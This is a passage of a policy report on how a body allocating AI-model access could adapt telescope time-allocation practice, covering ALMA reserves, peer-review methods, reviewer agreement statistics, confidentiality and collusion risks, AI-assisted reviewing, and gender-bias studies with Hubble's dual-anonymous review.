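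ALMA adopted a third approach in 2026. Europe can now promise part of its share to teams that build new equipment for the telescope. Staff first fill the places in the top grade by rank, regardless of who applied. A builder's proposal that misses out then gets priority for the remaining time, if it reached the minimum rank required of every proposal. This works like filling open places first, except that all the builders' hours, including those they won on rank alone, count towards a ceiling of 10 per cent of Europe's share, about 145 hours. Under a ceiling of 15 awards in the invented round, the group would take eight open places and only seven reserved ones, and the other eight reserved places would return to the general list.

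The same rule hides the builders' status from reviewers. Their proposals must not mention it, and the PIs declare it to the observatory within 24 hours after the deadline. A body allocating AI access could do the same for reserved places, so that reviewers would not mark an application up or down for being eligible.

The pools also have to be set before the first cut of applications. Until 2019, ALMA's review panels dropped about 30 per cent of proposals after the first scoring, before any discussion. The observatory set this cut separately for each region, so that every region still had requests for at least twice its hours (Carpenter and Corvillón 2026, *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA*). It therefore cut a larger share of proposals in Europe, where competition was greater, than in Chile (Carpenter, Corvillón and colleagues 2022, *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process*).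 If the AI body discussed only its best 150 applications, it would want at least 30 of them to come from the group with 15 reserved places. Otherwise it might finish the review with only 12 applicants for those places.

### Time that nobody uses

Some winners don't use the access they get. Telescopes deal with this largely by accepting more projects than they expect to have time for. In 2025 ALMA accepted 211 projects in its top two grades, which needed 4,159 hours on the main antennas, about as many as it expected to have. It then accepted another 317 in a third grade, needing 3,884 hours, as contingency for changes in weather and efficiency. Unfinished projects in the top grade stay in the queue for a second year, and the others lapse unless the team applies again and wins. ALMA can also commission work to fill gaps it expects. In July 2025 it announced a filler programme that staff scientists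 had proposed for hours when the main antennas might otherwise have stood idle (ALMA, 2025).

Computing centres are stricter with individual users. Oak Ridge takes computing time back from INCITE projects that fall behind during the calendar year. A project that has used less than 10 per cent of its award by 1 May can lose up to 30 per cent of what remains. If it is still below 10 per cent on 1 September, it can lose up to 75 per cent. ACCESS prevents some of the waste by normally releasing half of a project's credits at the start and the rest when the project requests them and submits a progress report.

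Whether a body that allocates AI access needs such rules depends on its supply contract. If it rents chips by the hour, any hour that goes unused is lost, as at a telescope. If it buys credits that stay valid for a year, it loses little when a user starts late, though the credits may be worth less once a newer model is out.

If the invented round used Oak Ridge's rules, the first check would come two months into the half-year. A health ministry that had used 6 of its 80 blocks by then, or 7.5 per cent, could lose 30 per cent of the other 74, about 22 blocks. This is hard on the people the reserve is for, because a ministry that has never used the model may spend those two months hiring someone and getting permission to upload patient records, while an experienced laboratory has its software ready on the first day. The body could start counting the time when the winner is ready, with a fixed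 limit on the delay.

The body also has to decide who receives returned blocks. If they go to the next applicant on the general list, the reserve shrinks a little with every late starter. Offering them first to the next applicant from the group the reserve is for would prevent that. Unused urgent blocks need a release date as well. If 400 of the 800 were still unused after four months, the body could make five more main awards, though the winners would have only two months to use them.

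### Merit and the guaranteed share

The objection to shares and reserves is that they give time to weaker projects. This sometimes happens at ALMA, where a European proposal can miss out while a lower-ranked Chilean one gets in. In the invented round, filling the reserved places first replaces five of the top 75 applicants with lower-ranked ones, while filling the open places first replaces thirteen.

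The loss from a reserve depends on how much the projects it admits differ from those they replace. If De Becker is right that most applications in a typical call are good, replacing the seventy-third with the ninetieth probably loses little. The loss grows with the size of the reserve and with how far down the list the body has to go, which could be a long way with 23 awards for the group. A minimum rank, like the one ALMA applies to its equipment builders, limits the loss. Places that no acceptable applicant can fill should go back to the open list.

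Supporters of shares reply that the array in Chile would not exist without the partners' money, and that guaranteed time makes that money easier to raise. Intelsat used the same reasoning when it tied investment to use. On this view, a European applicant who loses out to a lower-ranked Chilean has still gained from the arrangement, because without it neither would have had a telescope to apply for.

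CERN's members pay without a guaranteed share, but its experiments are collaborations of hundreds or thousands of physicists from many countries, so nearly every member's scientists take part in whatever the committees choose. An AI body would lack that advantage, because a block of model time goes to one team. A state whose applicants won nothing for three rounds would have nothing to show its taxpayers, and would probably want either a guaranteed share or its money back. The Canadian figures suggest that the body could make a milder promise, that each member's awards will roughly match its contribution over several years, with a correction only if the two differ too much.

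The argument from payment justifies shares for the states that pay, and those will mostly be rich. It doesn't support the 15 places for states without a frontier developer, many of which would contribute little or nothing. This limit matters more for AI than for astronomy. The 15 places have to be justified by need, or by the benefit of reaching people the market doesn't serve, and the paying members have to agree to bear the burden. They could divide it the way ALMA does when it gives time to outsiders, with each partner giving up time in proportion to its share.

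The body would also have to choose the right group for the reserve. Switzerland and Norway may have no frontier developer, but their universities are rich and write strong applications. Because reserved places go to the best-ranked members of the group, those universities could take most of them and leave the Kenyan agency no better off. An income limit like Gavi's would serve the reserve's purpose better. It would also shrink the pool of eligible applicants, and a body that combined it with a strict minimum rank might have to give places back.

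## Reviewing and ranking the proposals

A body that has divided its supply into pools still has to rank applications to fill them. Facilities do this either by panel review, in which a small committee meets to discuss the proposals, or by distributed peer review, in which the applicants review one another's proposals without meeting. ALMA moved from panels to distributed review in 2021, and its records from before and after the change are the best evidence on how the two methods compare.

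### How a panel works

ALMA's panels worked much like those of the European Southern Observatory (ESO), which runs several other large telescopes in Chile. As of 2024, ESO still sent about half of its proposals to panels.

1. Staff sort the proposals by subject and give each panel of six to eight scientists a batch. ALMA's batches averaged 97 proposals.
2. Every member reads the whole batch alone, apart from proposals that raise a conflict of interest, and scores each one.
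3. Staff average the scores and set the weakest proposals aside. At ESO a proposal can come back if its scores differ widely or a panel member asks for it.
4. The panel meets. At ESO one member introduces each surviving proposal, the others respond, and everyone grades it again in a secret vote.
5. Staff rank the proposals by their new averages. At ALMA, each applicant received a single report summing up the panel's opinion.

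Some reviewers are harsher than others, so ESO puts their grades on a common scale before averaging them. Patat (2018), in *Peer-review under review*, gives the formula. If a reviewer gave a proposal the grade *g*, the adjusted grade is

*g′ = M + (S ÷ s) × (g − m)*

where *m* and *s* are the average and the spread of that reviewer's own grades, and *M* and *S* are the typical average and spread across all reviewers. ESO's scale runs from 1 (best) to 5. Suppose a harsh reviewer's grades average 3.0 with a spread of 0.4, while a typical reviewer's average 2.4 with a spread of 0.6. The harsh reviewer's 2.6 becomes 2.4 + 1.5 × (−0.4), or 1.8, because 2.6 was high praise from that person.

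This corrects for a harsh reviewer but not for a weak batch of proposals. ALMA merged its panels' lists by treating the best proposal in one panel as equal to the best in any other. If a body allocating AI access did the same with separate panels for medicine and software security, it would be assuming that both fields had submitted equally good proposals.

### How applicants review each other

Distributed review at ALMA takes five steps, under the 2026 rules in ALMA's *Overview of Distributed Peer Review*.

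1. Each team names one member as its reviewer when it applies. A principal investigator without a doctorate can serve with the help of a mentor who has one. One person can review on behalf of at most three proposals.
2. Staff send the reviewer ten other teams' proposals, without the applicants' names, and replace any that raise a conflict of interest.
3. The reviewer ranks the ten from 1 (strongest) to 10 and writes a short review of each. If the reviewer misses the deadline, ALMA disqualifies the reviewer's own proposal.
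4. Reviewers can then read what the other nine wrote about the same proposals and change their own ranks and comments. This step is optional.
5. ALMA discards each proposal's worst rank, averages the other nine, adjusts for the number of proposals in each field and sorts the results.

The threat of disqualification gets reviewers to submit on time. Donovan Meyer, Corvillón and colleagues report in *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022) that reviewers submitted 1,492 of the 1,497 sets on time in the first full year. After a short grace period, ALMA had to reject only one proposal.

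### Who does the work

ALMA switched because its panels had become too hard to staff. It needed 49 reviewers in 2011 and 158 in 2019. A manager at the James Webb Space Telescope described the same difficulty to Physics Today: "We had to recruit 600 reviewers. It's hard."

In the invented round, ten panels of eight could share the 1,000 applications, with each member reading 100, for 8,000 assessments. Under distributed review, each applicant would rank ten other applications, for 10,000 assessments. The totals are close, but the time reviewers spend on each assessment would differ greatly between the two methods.

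Merrifield and Saari (2009), in *Telescope time without tears*, describe the 113 proposals that Merrifield had to assess for ESO. Even with only 15 minutes to read each one and five to grade it and write about it, assessing them would take a full working week. At that pace, each panellist in the invented round would need about 33 hours, and all 80 would need about 4,000 hours in total, including two days of meetings. ALMA's *Guidelines for Reviewers* allows two to three days for a set of ten. If each of the 1,000 applicants reviewed a set, that would take 16,000 to 24,000 hours.

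Distributed review would therefore take four to six times as much labour, and each application would get 16 to 24 hours of attention instead of about four. It would also shift the work to the applicants. The body would no longer have to find 80 experts with a week or more to spare, but a small clinic would give up two or three days of someone's time for a 1 in 13 chance of a main award.

ALMA's 2021 round took 15 weeks from the deadline to the decisions, more than half of a six-month round. Reviewers had four weeks for the first stage. The AI body could probably allow less time, since ESO gave volunteers two weeks in a 2018 trial and 167 of 172 finished.

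### The 2026 comparison

Carpenter and Corvillón compared panel review with review by applicants across ALMA's main calls from 2011 to 2025, excluding the largest programmes. Panels judged about 12,000 proposals and applicants about 8,000, with roughly 80,000 individual reviews under each system. The journal PNAS has accepted the study, according to ESO's *Comparison of Panel Review and Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (2026).

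The study was not an experiment, because ALMA did not put the same proposals through both systems. ALMA also began hiding applicants' names from reviewers the year it switched systems, so the study cannot fully separate the effects of the two changes.

Carpenter and Corvillón found that, with few exceptions, the same kinds of proposal did well under distributed review as under panels, whether they grouped proposals by the applicants' region, gender and experience or by the type of observation. The range of subjects was also similar. Applicants label their proposals with keywords from a list of 58, and under both systems about 87 per cent of the keywords in use appeared among the top 15 per cent of proposals. A thousand reviewers together seem able to keep a balance between fields, even though each reads only ten proposals. ALMA also adjusts the ranking by field, though the balance was no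 worse in the two years when it did not.

Reviewers disagreed widely. Under distributed review, 26 per cent of proposals were ranked first by one reviewer and last by another. Two reviewers who had ranked the same pair of proposals put them in the same order 56 to 57 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

Carpenter and Corvillón could not compare the spread of ranks directly, because panellists had each scored about 100 proposals instead of ranking ten. They used the old scores to calculate how often two panellists agreed. When one put a proposal in the best tenth, a second did the same 19 per cent of the time and put it in the worst tenth about 5 per cent of the time. Carpenter and Corvillón then simulated reviewers who ranked sets of ten and agreed and disagreed at those rates. In the table below, the spread is the typical distance between a proposal's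 individual ranks and their average. The figures for random and perfect ranking come from simulations by Donovan Meyer and colleagues.

| | Random ranking | Distributed review | Panels before meeting | Panels after meeting | Perfect agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two reviewers put a pair in the same order | 50% | 56–57% | 56–57% | 63–71% | 100% |
| Spread of a proposal's ranks | 2.9 | 2.63 | 2.59 | 2.40 | 1.1 |

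Reviewers' rankings in distributed review are much closer to random than to perfect agreement, but so were panel members' rankings before they met. Under either system, the disagreement therefore seems to come from scientists judging independently. With panels, applicants didn't see the disagreement because they received only the final report.

Averaging the reviewers' ranks reduces the noise. If individual ranks scatter by about 2.6 places, the average of ten has an error of about 0.8 (2.6 divided by the square root of ten). Reviewers as a group clearly prefer an application that averages 3 to one that averages 6, but the difference between 3.2 and 3.6 means almost nothing. In the invented round, dozens of applications would probably fall that close to the cut-off, which is one argument for drawing lots among them.

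### What discussion changes

Panel meetings reduced disagreement less than one might expect. The spread after a meeting was 8.7 per cent smaller than under distributed review. The share of discussed proposals that received both a first and a last place in the simulation fell from 30 to 17 per cent. Even after discussion, a proposal that one panellist ranked in the top tenth had an 18 per cent chance of being in another panellist's bottom half.

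However, the meetings changed the top rankings considerably. Of the proposals in the top 15 per cent beforehand, 31 per cent would have dropped out of that group afterwards. Nobody knows whether the proposals that replaced them were better, because Carpenter and Corvillón did not track what the projects discovered. Panellists who agree after talking may have cleared up a misunderstanding or given way to a confident colleague. Carpenter and Corvillón also cite studies in which separate panels judged the same proposals and reached quite different results, even though each panel had settled on a common view.

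Reading other people's comments is a weak substitute for a meeting. In ALMA's optional second stage, where reviewers can read each other's comments, they changed only 6.5 per cent of their ranks, mostly by one place. ALMA's scientific advisers have repeatedly asked the observatory to make this stage compulsory. In March 2026 another committee declined to support this, because only 8 per cent of the reviewers who took part had changed their comments, and the typical change was 34 characters long (ALMA, 2026).

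ALMA warns in its summary of the study that the two systems might rank a particular proposal differently. That may not matter much to the body as a whole, but it matters a great deal to the drug-discovery team just below the cut-off. However, a different panel might have changed that team's result just as much.

### How much two panels would agree

Patat measured this last effect at ESO, using eight years of reviews that covered about 15,000 proposals, more than 500 reviewers and over 140,000 grades that reviewers gave before meeting. When one reviewer put a proposal in the best quarter, another reviewer on the same panel did so about a third of the time, against a quarter by chance. Patat's model of the process estimated that two whole panels of six would share about 55 per cent of their best quarter and about the same proportion of their worst, but only about a third of each middle quarter.

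If two six-member panels each graded all 1,000 applications in the hypothetical round, about 112 of the first panel's top 250 would be missing from the second panel's top 250. This estimate is based on grades given before any meeting, but only a joint meeting could bring the two panels closer to agreement.

ESO then tried distributed review. Kerzendorf, Patat and colleagues (2020), in *Distributed peer review enhanced with natural language processing and machine learning*, asked 172 volunteers to review one another's proposals while the usual panels reviewed the same proposals for the actual allocation. To measure consistency, they repeatedly drew two separate groups of three from each proposal's reviewers and compared the groups' average scores. The two groups agreed on about 40 per cent of the proposals in the top quarter, the same rate as for groups of three ESO panel members before their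 panels met. The volunteers made up 23 per cent of the applicants in that round and may have been keener than the rest.

An earlier trial at the Gemini Observatory compared applicants' rankings of proposals with those of the regular committee. According to *The Gemini Observatory Fast Turnaround Program* (2014), the two agreed most on the weakest proposals. The committee's top-ranked proposals were not included, so the trial could not show whether applicants would also have ranked them highly.

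ESO has since made distributed review a regular procedure, and *Distributed Peer Review at ESO* (Jerabkova, Patat and colleagues, 2025) describes plans to extend it to fast-track requests. These results are somewhat reassuring for a body allocating AI access, since applicants seem to judge about as consistently as the experts a facility would invite. But astronomers share a training and a rough idea of what good work is, and nobody has run such a trial with hospitals, software firms and ministries ranking one another's proposals.

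### Matching reviewers to proposals

It is easier to find experts for each proposal among a thousand reviewers than among 80, provided someone can match the proposals to the right people. ALMA at first matched them by keywords and spent three to five days each round correcting poor matches by hand. *Enhancing Peer Review in Astronomy* (Carpenter, Corvillón and Shah, 2024) describes the software that took over the matching in 2023.

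The software learns 50 topics from the words in about 17,000 ALMA proposals and gives each new proposal a profile, a list of 50 numbers showing how much it draws on each topic. A reviewer's profile is the average of the profiles of proposals that person has worked on. If *p* is the proposal's profile and *r* the reviewer's, their similarity is

*S = (p · r) ÷ (|p| × |r|)*

which runs from 0 for no shared topics to 1 for the same mix. Staff block any pairing with a known conflict of interest. The software then finds the best available reviewers for the proposal that is hardest to match, moves on to the next hardest, and leaves popular subjects until last. In its first year the share of reviewers reporting expertise in their assigned proposals rose by 20 percentage points, and nobody had to correct a serious mismatch by hand.

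Putting the hardest cases first would suit a body allocating AI access, because it would receive a few applications from each of many unrelated fields. In its first round, though, it would have no past proposals to learn from. ESO and STScI infer expertise from publications instead, but a health agency may have no publications.

Poor matches between reviewers and proposals can hurt a proposal's ranking. In ALMA's first year of distributed review, Donovan Meyer and colleagues found that reviewers who said they knew little or nothing about a proposal's subject tended to rank it below average. If the health agency were the only applicant working on nurses' questions, most of its reviewers would know little or nothing about its subject. Their written feedback might be just as good, though, since ALMA later found that comments from reviewers who called themselves outsiders were as good as those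 from experts.

### What applicants complain about

An astronomer at Johns Hopkins University told Physics Today about distributed review, "Most people are frustrated. It seems chaotic." Other users worried about the lack of discussion and about graduate students judging senior scientists' work. Observatory managers replied that surveys show most applicants are satisfied and that junior reviewers take the job seriously.

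The surveys partly support the managers. After ALMA's first full year, 46 per cent of principal investigators answered a questionnaire, and they rated 73 per cent of individual comments as at least somewhat helpful. However, applicants who had been through panel review were two to three times as likely to call the panel's report fully clear and accurate. The most common complaint about distributed review was that some of the comments were poor. Many applicants also objected to how widely reviewers' rankings of their proposals varied. Four suspected that a reviewer had ranked the list in reverse order, but staff checked and found that none had.

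These ratings are not very reliable, because applicants preferred comments that came with a good rank. In 2025 ALMA therefore asked reviewers to rate other reviewers' comments on proposals they had also read, without seeing the ranks. The 228 volunteers rated 54 per cent of the comments as high quality, 36 per cent as adequate and 10 per cent as low. Students' comments were rated as highly as those of senior scientists. The volunteers had put more effort than others into their own reviews, but it isn't clear whether that made them harsher or more lenient.

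If 10 per cent of reviews are poor and each applicant receives ten, the chance that an applicant gets at least one poor review is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Carpenter and Corvillón suspect that compulsory reviewing contributes to poor reviews, since people who would have turned down an invitation now have to take part. On a panel, the chair and other members would notice a careless report, but in the hypothetical round, staff would have to find perhaps 1,000 poor reviews among 10,000.

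### Paying reviewers for agreement

Merrifield, an astronomer, and Saari, a specialist in the mathematics of voting, expected this problem when they proposed distributed review. They also expected reviewers to vote tactically, since every reviewer is a competitor. They proposed rewarding reviewers who matched the consensus.

Under their scheme, reviewers rank proposals in the order they think the whole community would choose, not the order they prefer themselves. The observatory combines all the lists into one. It then takes the proposals that a reviewer ranked, notes their order in the combined list, and adds up how many places each one lies from where the reviewer put it. If *m* is the number of proposals in the set and *D* is this total, the reviewer's score is

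*Q = 1 − D ÷ (m² ÷ 2)*

For ten proposals, *m² ÷ 2* is 50. A reviewer who ranked every proposal one place off would have a *D* of 10 and score 0.8. Ranking the ten exactly backwards gives a *D* of 50 and a score of 0, and ranking at random gives an average score of about 0.34. Proposals from reviewers with high scores would move up a few places, and proposals from reviewers with very low scores would move down.

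Merrifield and Saari tested the idea in a simulation with 100 applicants, in which 85 per cent of reviewers were competent, 10 per cent ranked at random and 5 per cent deliberately reversed their lists. The scores separated the three groups fairly well, and removing the worst scorers improved the final ranking. Merrifield and Saari argued that a small bonus would do little harm, because it could affect only proposals in the middle of the list, where the choice is fairly arbitrary anyway.

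ALMA adopted distributed review without the bonus. Carpenter, Corvillón and colleagues (2022) explain in *Update on the Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Process after Cycle 8* that the observatory believed reviewers disagreed mostly because of honest differences of opinion. The 2026 comparison supports that belief, since invited experts with no proposal at stake in the same ranking disagreed just as much. It also undermines the simulation, which assumed that competent reviewers could place a proposal within ten positions of its true rank out of 100. ALMA's reviewers agree far less than that assumption implies, so many honest reviewers would probably miss the bonus and some would be penalized.

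The bonus for agreeing with other reviewers would be even worse for a body that allocates access to AI. Suppose most applicants were universities. A reviewer who was impressed by a health agency's plan, but expected the others to find it dull, would gain by ranking it low.

Rewarding good comments would be safer. Kerzendorf and colleagues suggest using applicants' ratings to identify helpful reviewers, though those ratings may partly reflect how generous the reviewer was. Having fellow reviewers rate the comments without seeing the ranks, as in ALMA's 2025 survey, would avoid that problem. ALMA relies on punishment instead, and can disqualify the proposal of anyone who does not review in good faith.

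### Rivals and friends

Astronomers compete for telescope time and sometimes for discoveries, but they publish their results, and few would profit from ruining another team. Applicants for AI access could include two companies developing the same drug, or laboratories in hostile states. They would have reason to abuse distributed review, both to mark a rival down and to read its plans.

A reviewer acting alone would find it fairly hard to lower a rival's average rank. Suppose nine honest reviewers rank an application third and a competitor ranks it tenth. The average of all ten ranks is 3.7, but ALMA's current rule discards the tenth place, so the average stays at 3. If two of the ten reviewers are hostile, the rule discards only one of their ranks and the average is about 3.8. If a state controlled 50 of the 1,000 reviewers and staff assigned proposals at random, about 9 per cent of applications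 would get two or more of the 50. Matching reviewers to proposals by expertise would raise that share in fields where the state had many applicants.

ALMA's rule doesn't stop friends from marking each other up. If eight reviewers rank a proposal fifth and two friends rank it first, its average improves from 5 to 4.2. Computer scientists, who have reviewed conference papers this way for decades, call groups that trade such favours collusion rings. A ring works only if its members receive one another's work, and ALMA makes that difficult. Its software assigns the proposals, whereas some conferences let reviewers bid for the papers they want. It counts a reviewer and an applicant as having a conflict of interest if they have worked together on three or more recent proposals, and in small specialities it limits how many proposals on one topic a reviewer can get. Carpenter and Corvillón did not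 look for collusion, so their study doesn't show how well these measures work.

The more serious danger is that reviewers learn their rivals' plans, which benefits them even if they rank the proposals honestly. A company's application might reveal which molecules it intends to test, and a water utility's might reveal which of its systems it suspects are insecure. Panel review would show each application to eight people the body had chosen, while distributed review would show it to ten competing applicants. Kerzendorf and colleagues list this as one of distributed review's two main disadvantages, noting that their trial involved 167 reviewers instead of 78. In ALMA's 2021 survey, 23 per cent of principal investigators worried more about confidentiality than they had under panels, even though they had only unpublished astronomy to protect.

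ALMA requires reviewers to keep proposals secret and destroy their copies, and a reviewer who breaks the rules risks disqualification. That may deter an astronomer who needs the telescope, but a company would gain far more by learning a competitor's drug target than it would lose by having its application disqualified. Matching reviewers to proposals by subject makes the problem worse, because the person best qualified to judge a proposal is often the applicant's closest rival. An applicant could even write a proposal on a competitor's subject so that the matching software assigns them the competitor's proposal to review.

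Conflict-of-interest rules can exclude reviewers with obvious conflicts. ALMA lets reviewers decline to review a proposal that would study the same objects as their own for a similar purpose. But this relies on the reviewer's honesty, and a hostile state would not declare its interest.

It therefore makes sense to separate the applications by how much sensitive information they reveal. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 applicants are researchers who intend to publish, and the other 200 are companies, utilities and government agencies. The researchers could review one another's proposals, and two panels of eight outside experts could each read 100 of the rest. The body would then need 16 outside experts instead of 80, and it could pay them, bind them by contract and check their employers. If it divided the 75 main awards in proportion, the researchers would compete for 60 and the other applicants for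 15, and nobody would have to compare a proposal for open research with a confidential one. Panels would not remove the danger, since experts in drug discovery often work for drug companies, but vetting 16 people is much easier than vetting 1,000.

For less sensitive work, the body could review proposals the way the Webb telescope reviews small requests, since the reviewers, who grade separately, come from the telescope's own committee rather than from the applicants.

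### When AI writes the proposals and the reviews

Applicants can now use AI to produce a polished proposal in an afternoon. The ALMA telescope allows them to use it for tasks such as refining and organising their text but holds them responsible for the result, according to slides from KASI (2026), the Korean astronomy institute. ALMA's submissions stayed within 8 per cent of a stable level from 2015 to 2025, even as chatbots spread. Proposals for the Webb telescope rose by about 24 per cent between its last two cycles, but it is unclear from the count alone whether AI contributed.

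ALMA's reviewing duty may have helped to limit the number of proposals, because each extra one commits someone on the team to two or three days of reading. Merrifield and Saari wanted this effect because they feared that applicants who saw reviewing as a lottery would submit more proposals. This deterrent disappears if an applicant can also have a chatbot do the ten reviews.

ALMA does not allow its reviewers to use AI to rank proposals or assess their strengths and weaknesses, or to enter any part of a proposal into an AI tool. They can use AI to correct the grammar of a review once they have removed anything confidential. If a reviewer breaks these rules, ALMA can disqualify that reviewer's own proposal. But an observatory would find it hard to prove that someone had used a chatbot at home, so the rules probably depend on most astronomers wanting to obey them.

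Secret use would also weaken the ranking without anyone noticing. Averaging ten ranks works because reviewers make different mistakes. Suppose four of the ten asked the same model and received the same answer. If that answer were as error-prone as one person's, the ten ranks together would be only as reliable as about 4.5 independent ones. The proposal would still appear to have ten independent reviews, and they would seem to agree unusually well.

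A model may judge proposals better than a person, but the published tests on telescope proposals can't settle this. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, report that their system identified accepted proposals with 87 per cent accuracy. They had the abstracts of 13,411 successful Hubble proposals but no rejected ones, so they made substitutes by deleting sentences from the successful abstracts, shuffling the rest and replacing exact figures with vague words. The system had to tell intact abstracts from damaged ones. A reviewer in the invented round would have to choose between good applications, which is much harder.

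Wang and colleagues also had an AI author revise drafts in response to the AI reviewer's comments, and the acceptance rate rose by 66 per cent after two rounds. The same underlying model wrote and judged the drafts, so the increase may only show that the revisions matched that model's own judgments more closely. They also mention an earlier ESO pilot, which found little benefit in having ChatGPT score and rewrite five real proposals. Both tests used models far weaker than those of late 2026.

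ALMA could run a much better test with material it already has. It could run a current model on its own computers, give it the sets of ten proposals that past reviewers received, and count how often the model put a pair in the same order as a human reviewer. Two human reviewers agree on the order 56 to 57 per cent of the time. If a model did better, there would be a good case for adding it as an eleventh reviewer, though agreeing with astronomers wouldn't prove that its judgement was good.

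In the meantime, AI software could do safer jobs, such as searching the 10,000 reviews for signs of low effort and passing suspect reviews to a person. These signs include the same paragraph under several proposals or a summary with no criticism. The body would have to run this software on its own machines too, because the reviews describe confidential plans.

A body that allocates access to AI would face a conflict of interest that telescope committees do not. If it ranked applicants with its supplier's model, the supplier would be helping to decide which of its own competitors got time. If the body also sent the applications to the supplier's servers, the company could see what all 1,000 applicants planned to do. Running a downloadable model on the body's own chips would avoid both problems, but applicants could test their proposals on the same model and rewrite them until they scored well.

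## Measuring bias and hiding names

Reviewers disagree so much that luck decides many places near the cut-off, but over enough rounds luck affects every group equally. Bias doesn't average out, because if most reviewers mark down applications from institutions they have never heard of, a panel of ten will mark them down about as much as a single reviewer would. An observatory can't detect this bias from a single proposal, since nobody knows what rank the proposal deserved, so it has to look for groups that do worse round after round.

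### How a facility finds a pattern

The best-known search of this kind concerns the Hubble Space Telescope, which STScI also runs. Reid (2014), in *Gender-based Systematics in HST Proposal Selection*, counted 9,410 proposals from ten rounds between 2001 and 2012. Committees accepted 23.5 per cent of the proposals led by men (1,750 of 7,457) and 18.1 per cent of those led by women (353 of 1,953). STScI did not ask applicants for their gender, so Reid worked it out from names and web pages.

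The gap in any one round could have been chance. In 2012 it was three points. Women sent in 253 proposals that year, and with so few, chance alone can move the difference between men's and women's success rates by about six points either way. But men did better in all ten rounds, and again in 2013. If each round had been equally likely to favour men or women, men would come out ahead in all eleven about once in 2,000 tries.

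A persistent gap isn't proof of bias, because the groups may differ in other ways. Suppose one field has 100 proposals, 40 of them from women, and 10 awards. Another has 100 proposals, 10 of them from women, and 30 awards. If reviewers ignore gender, women can expect 4 awards in the first field and 3 in the second, which is 7 awards for 50 proposals, or 14 per cent. Men can expect 33 awards for 150 proposals, or 22 per cent. The eight-point gap arises because most of the women's proposals are in the field with fewer awards.

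Carpenter (2019), in *Systematics in the ALMA Proposal Review Rankings*, allowed for this in ALMA's first seven rounds by sorting proposals into groups by region, experience and field. The success rate that women could expect was

*the sum, over all groups, of (awards in the group × women's share of the group's proposals) ÷ the total number of women's proposals*

In 2016, 25.9 per cent of women's proposals and 32.8 per cent of men's received one of the top two grades. Based on region, experience and field, the predicted rates were 29.6 per cent for women and 31.1 per cent for men, so these factors explained only 1.5 points of the 6.9-point gap. Women did worse than predicted in all seven rounds, though the shortfall in any single round could have been due to chance.

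Adjusting for applicants' experience can also hide bias. Carpenter points out that people who win time are more likely to apply again. If reviewers favoured men ten years ago, men will be over-represented among today's experienced applicants, and the adjustment will count the effect of that old bias as an effect of experience. A facility that publishes only the adjusted figure could therefore look fairer than it is.

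At Hubble, the gap between men's and women's success rates varied with seniority. In 2011 and 2012, women who had finished their doctorates since 2000 did slightly better than men of the same generation, winning with 23 per cent of their proposals against 20 per cent. Among older applicants, women won with 24 of 203 proposals (12 per cent) and men with 188 of 860 (22 per cent). Reid could only speculate about the reason. The number of women on a panel made no measurable difference to women's success.

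Success rates also discard information, since a proposal that just missed counts the same as the worst one. ALMA therefore also compares the ranks of all proposals in each group, using the Anderson–Darling test. The test gives the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both groups' ranks came from the same distribution.

### What other observatories found

Men also did better, by varying amounts, at the other large observatories studied. Patat examined eight years of proposals at ESO and found that seniority explained most of the difference, according to *Gender Systematics in the NRAO Proposal Review System* (Hunt, Schwab and colleagues, 2021). Of the male PIs, 53 per cent were professional astronomers past the postdoctoral stage, compared with 34 per cent of the female PIs. A small but statistically significant gap remained. At ALMA, men's ranks were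 better mainly in the 2015 round, and Carpenter could not tell whether that round was a statistical fluke.

Hunt and colleagues studied proposals to use the telescopes of the US National Radio Astronomy Observatory, which receives about 300 every half-year. Until 2017 men's proposals ranked better than women's, and a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1 per cent of the time. The observatory then began discussing the gap with reviewers at the start of every panel meeting and recruited more women as reviewers, whose share of panel seats rose from 24 to 42 per cent. Over the next eight rounds, while reviewers could still see applicants' names, women ranked slightly better than men, by a margin that would arise by chance about one time in nine.

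The pattern varies between observatories. *ESA Science Programme Missions* (2024), a study of proposals for the European gamma-ray telescope INTEGRAL, found that women's success tended to rise with the years since their doctorate while men's rose less or not at all, whereas at Hubble the senior women had done worst. An AI body should not assume that it will have the same bias as any particular observatory, or that a remedy that worked in one place will work in another.

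### How Hubble hides names

STScI began with small changes in 2014. It took the PI's name off the front page, then cut first names to initials, then listed the team alphabetically so that reviewers could not easily tell who led it. Men still did better than women. In 2017 it invited Stefanie Johnson, a business professor at the University of Colorado who works on bias, to watch the panels with a graduate student, Jessica Kirk. Reid's *Hubble Cycle 26 TAC and Anonymous Peer Review* reports that they found no gender gap in the grades reviewers gave before meeting, but the usual gap in the final results. Nearly half of the panel discussions had focused partly on the people instead of the science.

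The following year STScI hid the whole team's identity. *HST Cycle 34* (Jones 2026) sets out the current rules. Applicants leave out names and affiliations, any description of the team, and links to personal web pages. They cite their own earlier work as if somebody else had written it, replacing "we showed" with the authors' names, and list their unpublished data as a private communication.

Reviewers must not guess who wrote a proposal or discuss the team's experience, and they must assume that the team can do the work. An STScI scientist sits in on every panel and can stop a discussion that breaks these rules. In *Doling out Hubble time with dual-anonymous evaluation*, Strolger and Natarajan (2019), who helped design and run the first anonymous review, describe a reviewer who wondered aloud which team had written a proposal. The reviewer actually wanted to know whether the team had data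 from other telescopes. The panel soon realised that the proposal should have included that information, with or without names.

STScI can disqualify a proposal for a serious breach but rarely does. It removed one of 489 proposals in 2018 and, according to its *HST Cycle 33* (2025), five of 833 in 2025.

Astronomers worried that an incompetent team could win with a plausible proposal. So after the ranking, panel members spend about 20 minutes reading statements of expertise for the proposals they have recommended. They can recommend disqualifying a team that clearly lacks the skills, but only by consensus and with a written justification. Inexperience with Hubble data is not a good enough reason. The panel can't give the freed time to another proposal, so members can't remove a team to make room for a favourite. Panels have not disqualified any team in eight years.

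That record suggests that teams able to write a winning Hubble proposal can usually carry it out. It is less reassuring for a body allocating AI access, because a good chatbot can write a convincing plan for a team that could never carry it out. The AI body would need to check teams' ability more thoroughly than 20 minutes of reading allows, and someone would have to know applicants' names much earlier to screen them for security. Staff who have no part in the ranking could do both jobs.

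### Did hiding names help women?

In *Dual-anonymization Yields Promising Results for Reducing Gender Bias*, Johnson and Kirk (2020) compared eleven Hubble rounds before the changes with five after them, a total of 15,545 applications. Women's success rate rose by about two percentage points in the later rounds, while men's hardly changed. Men still had the higher rate, by about two points instead of five.

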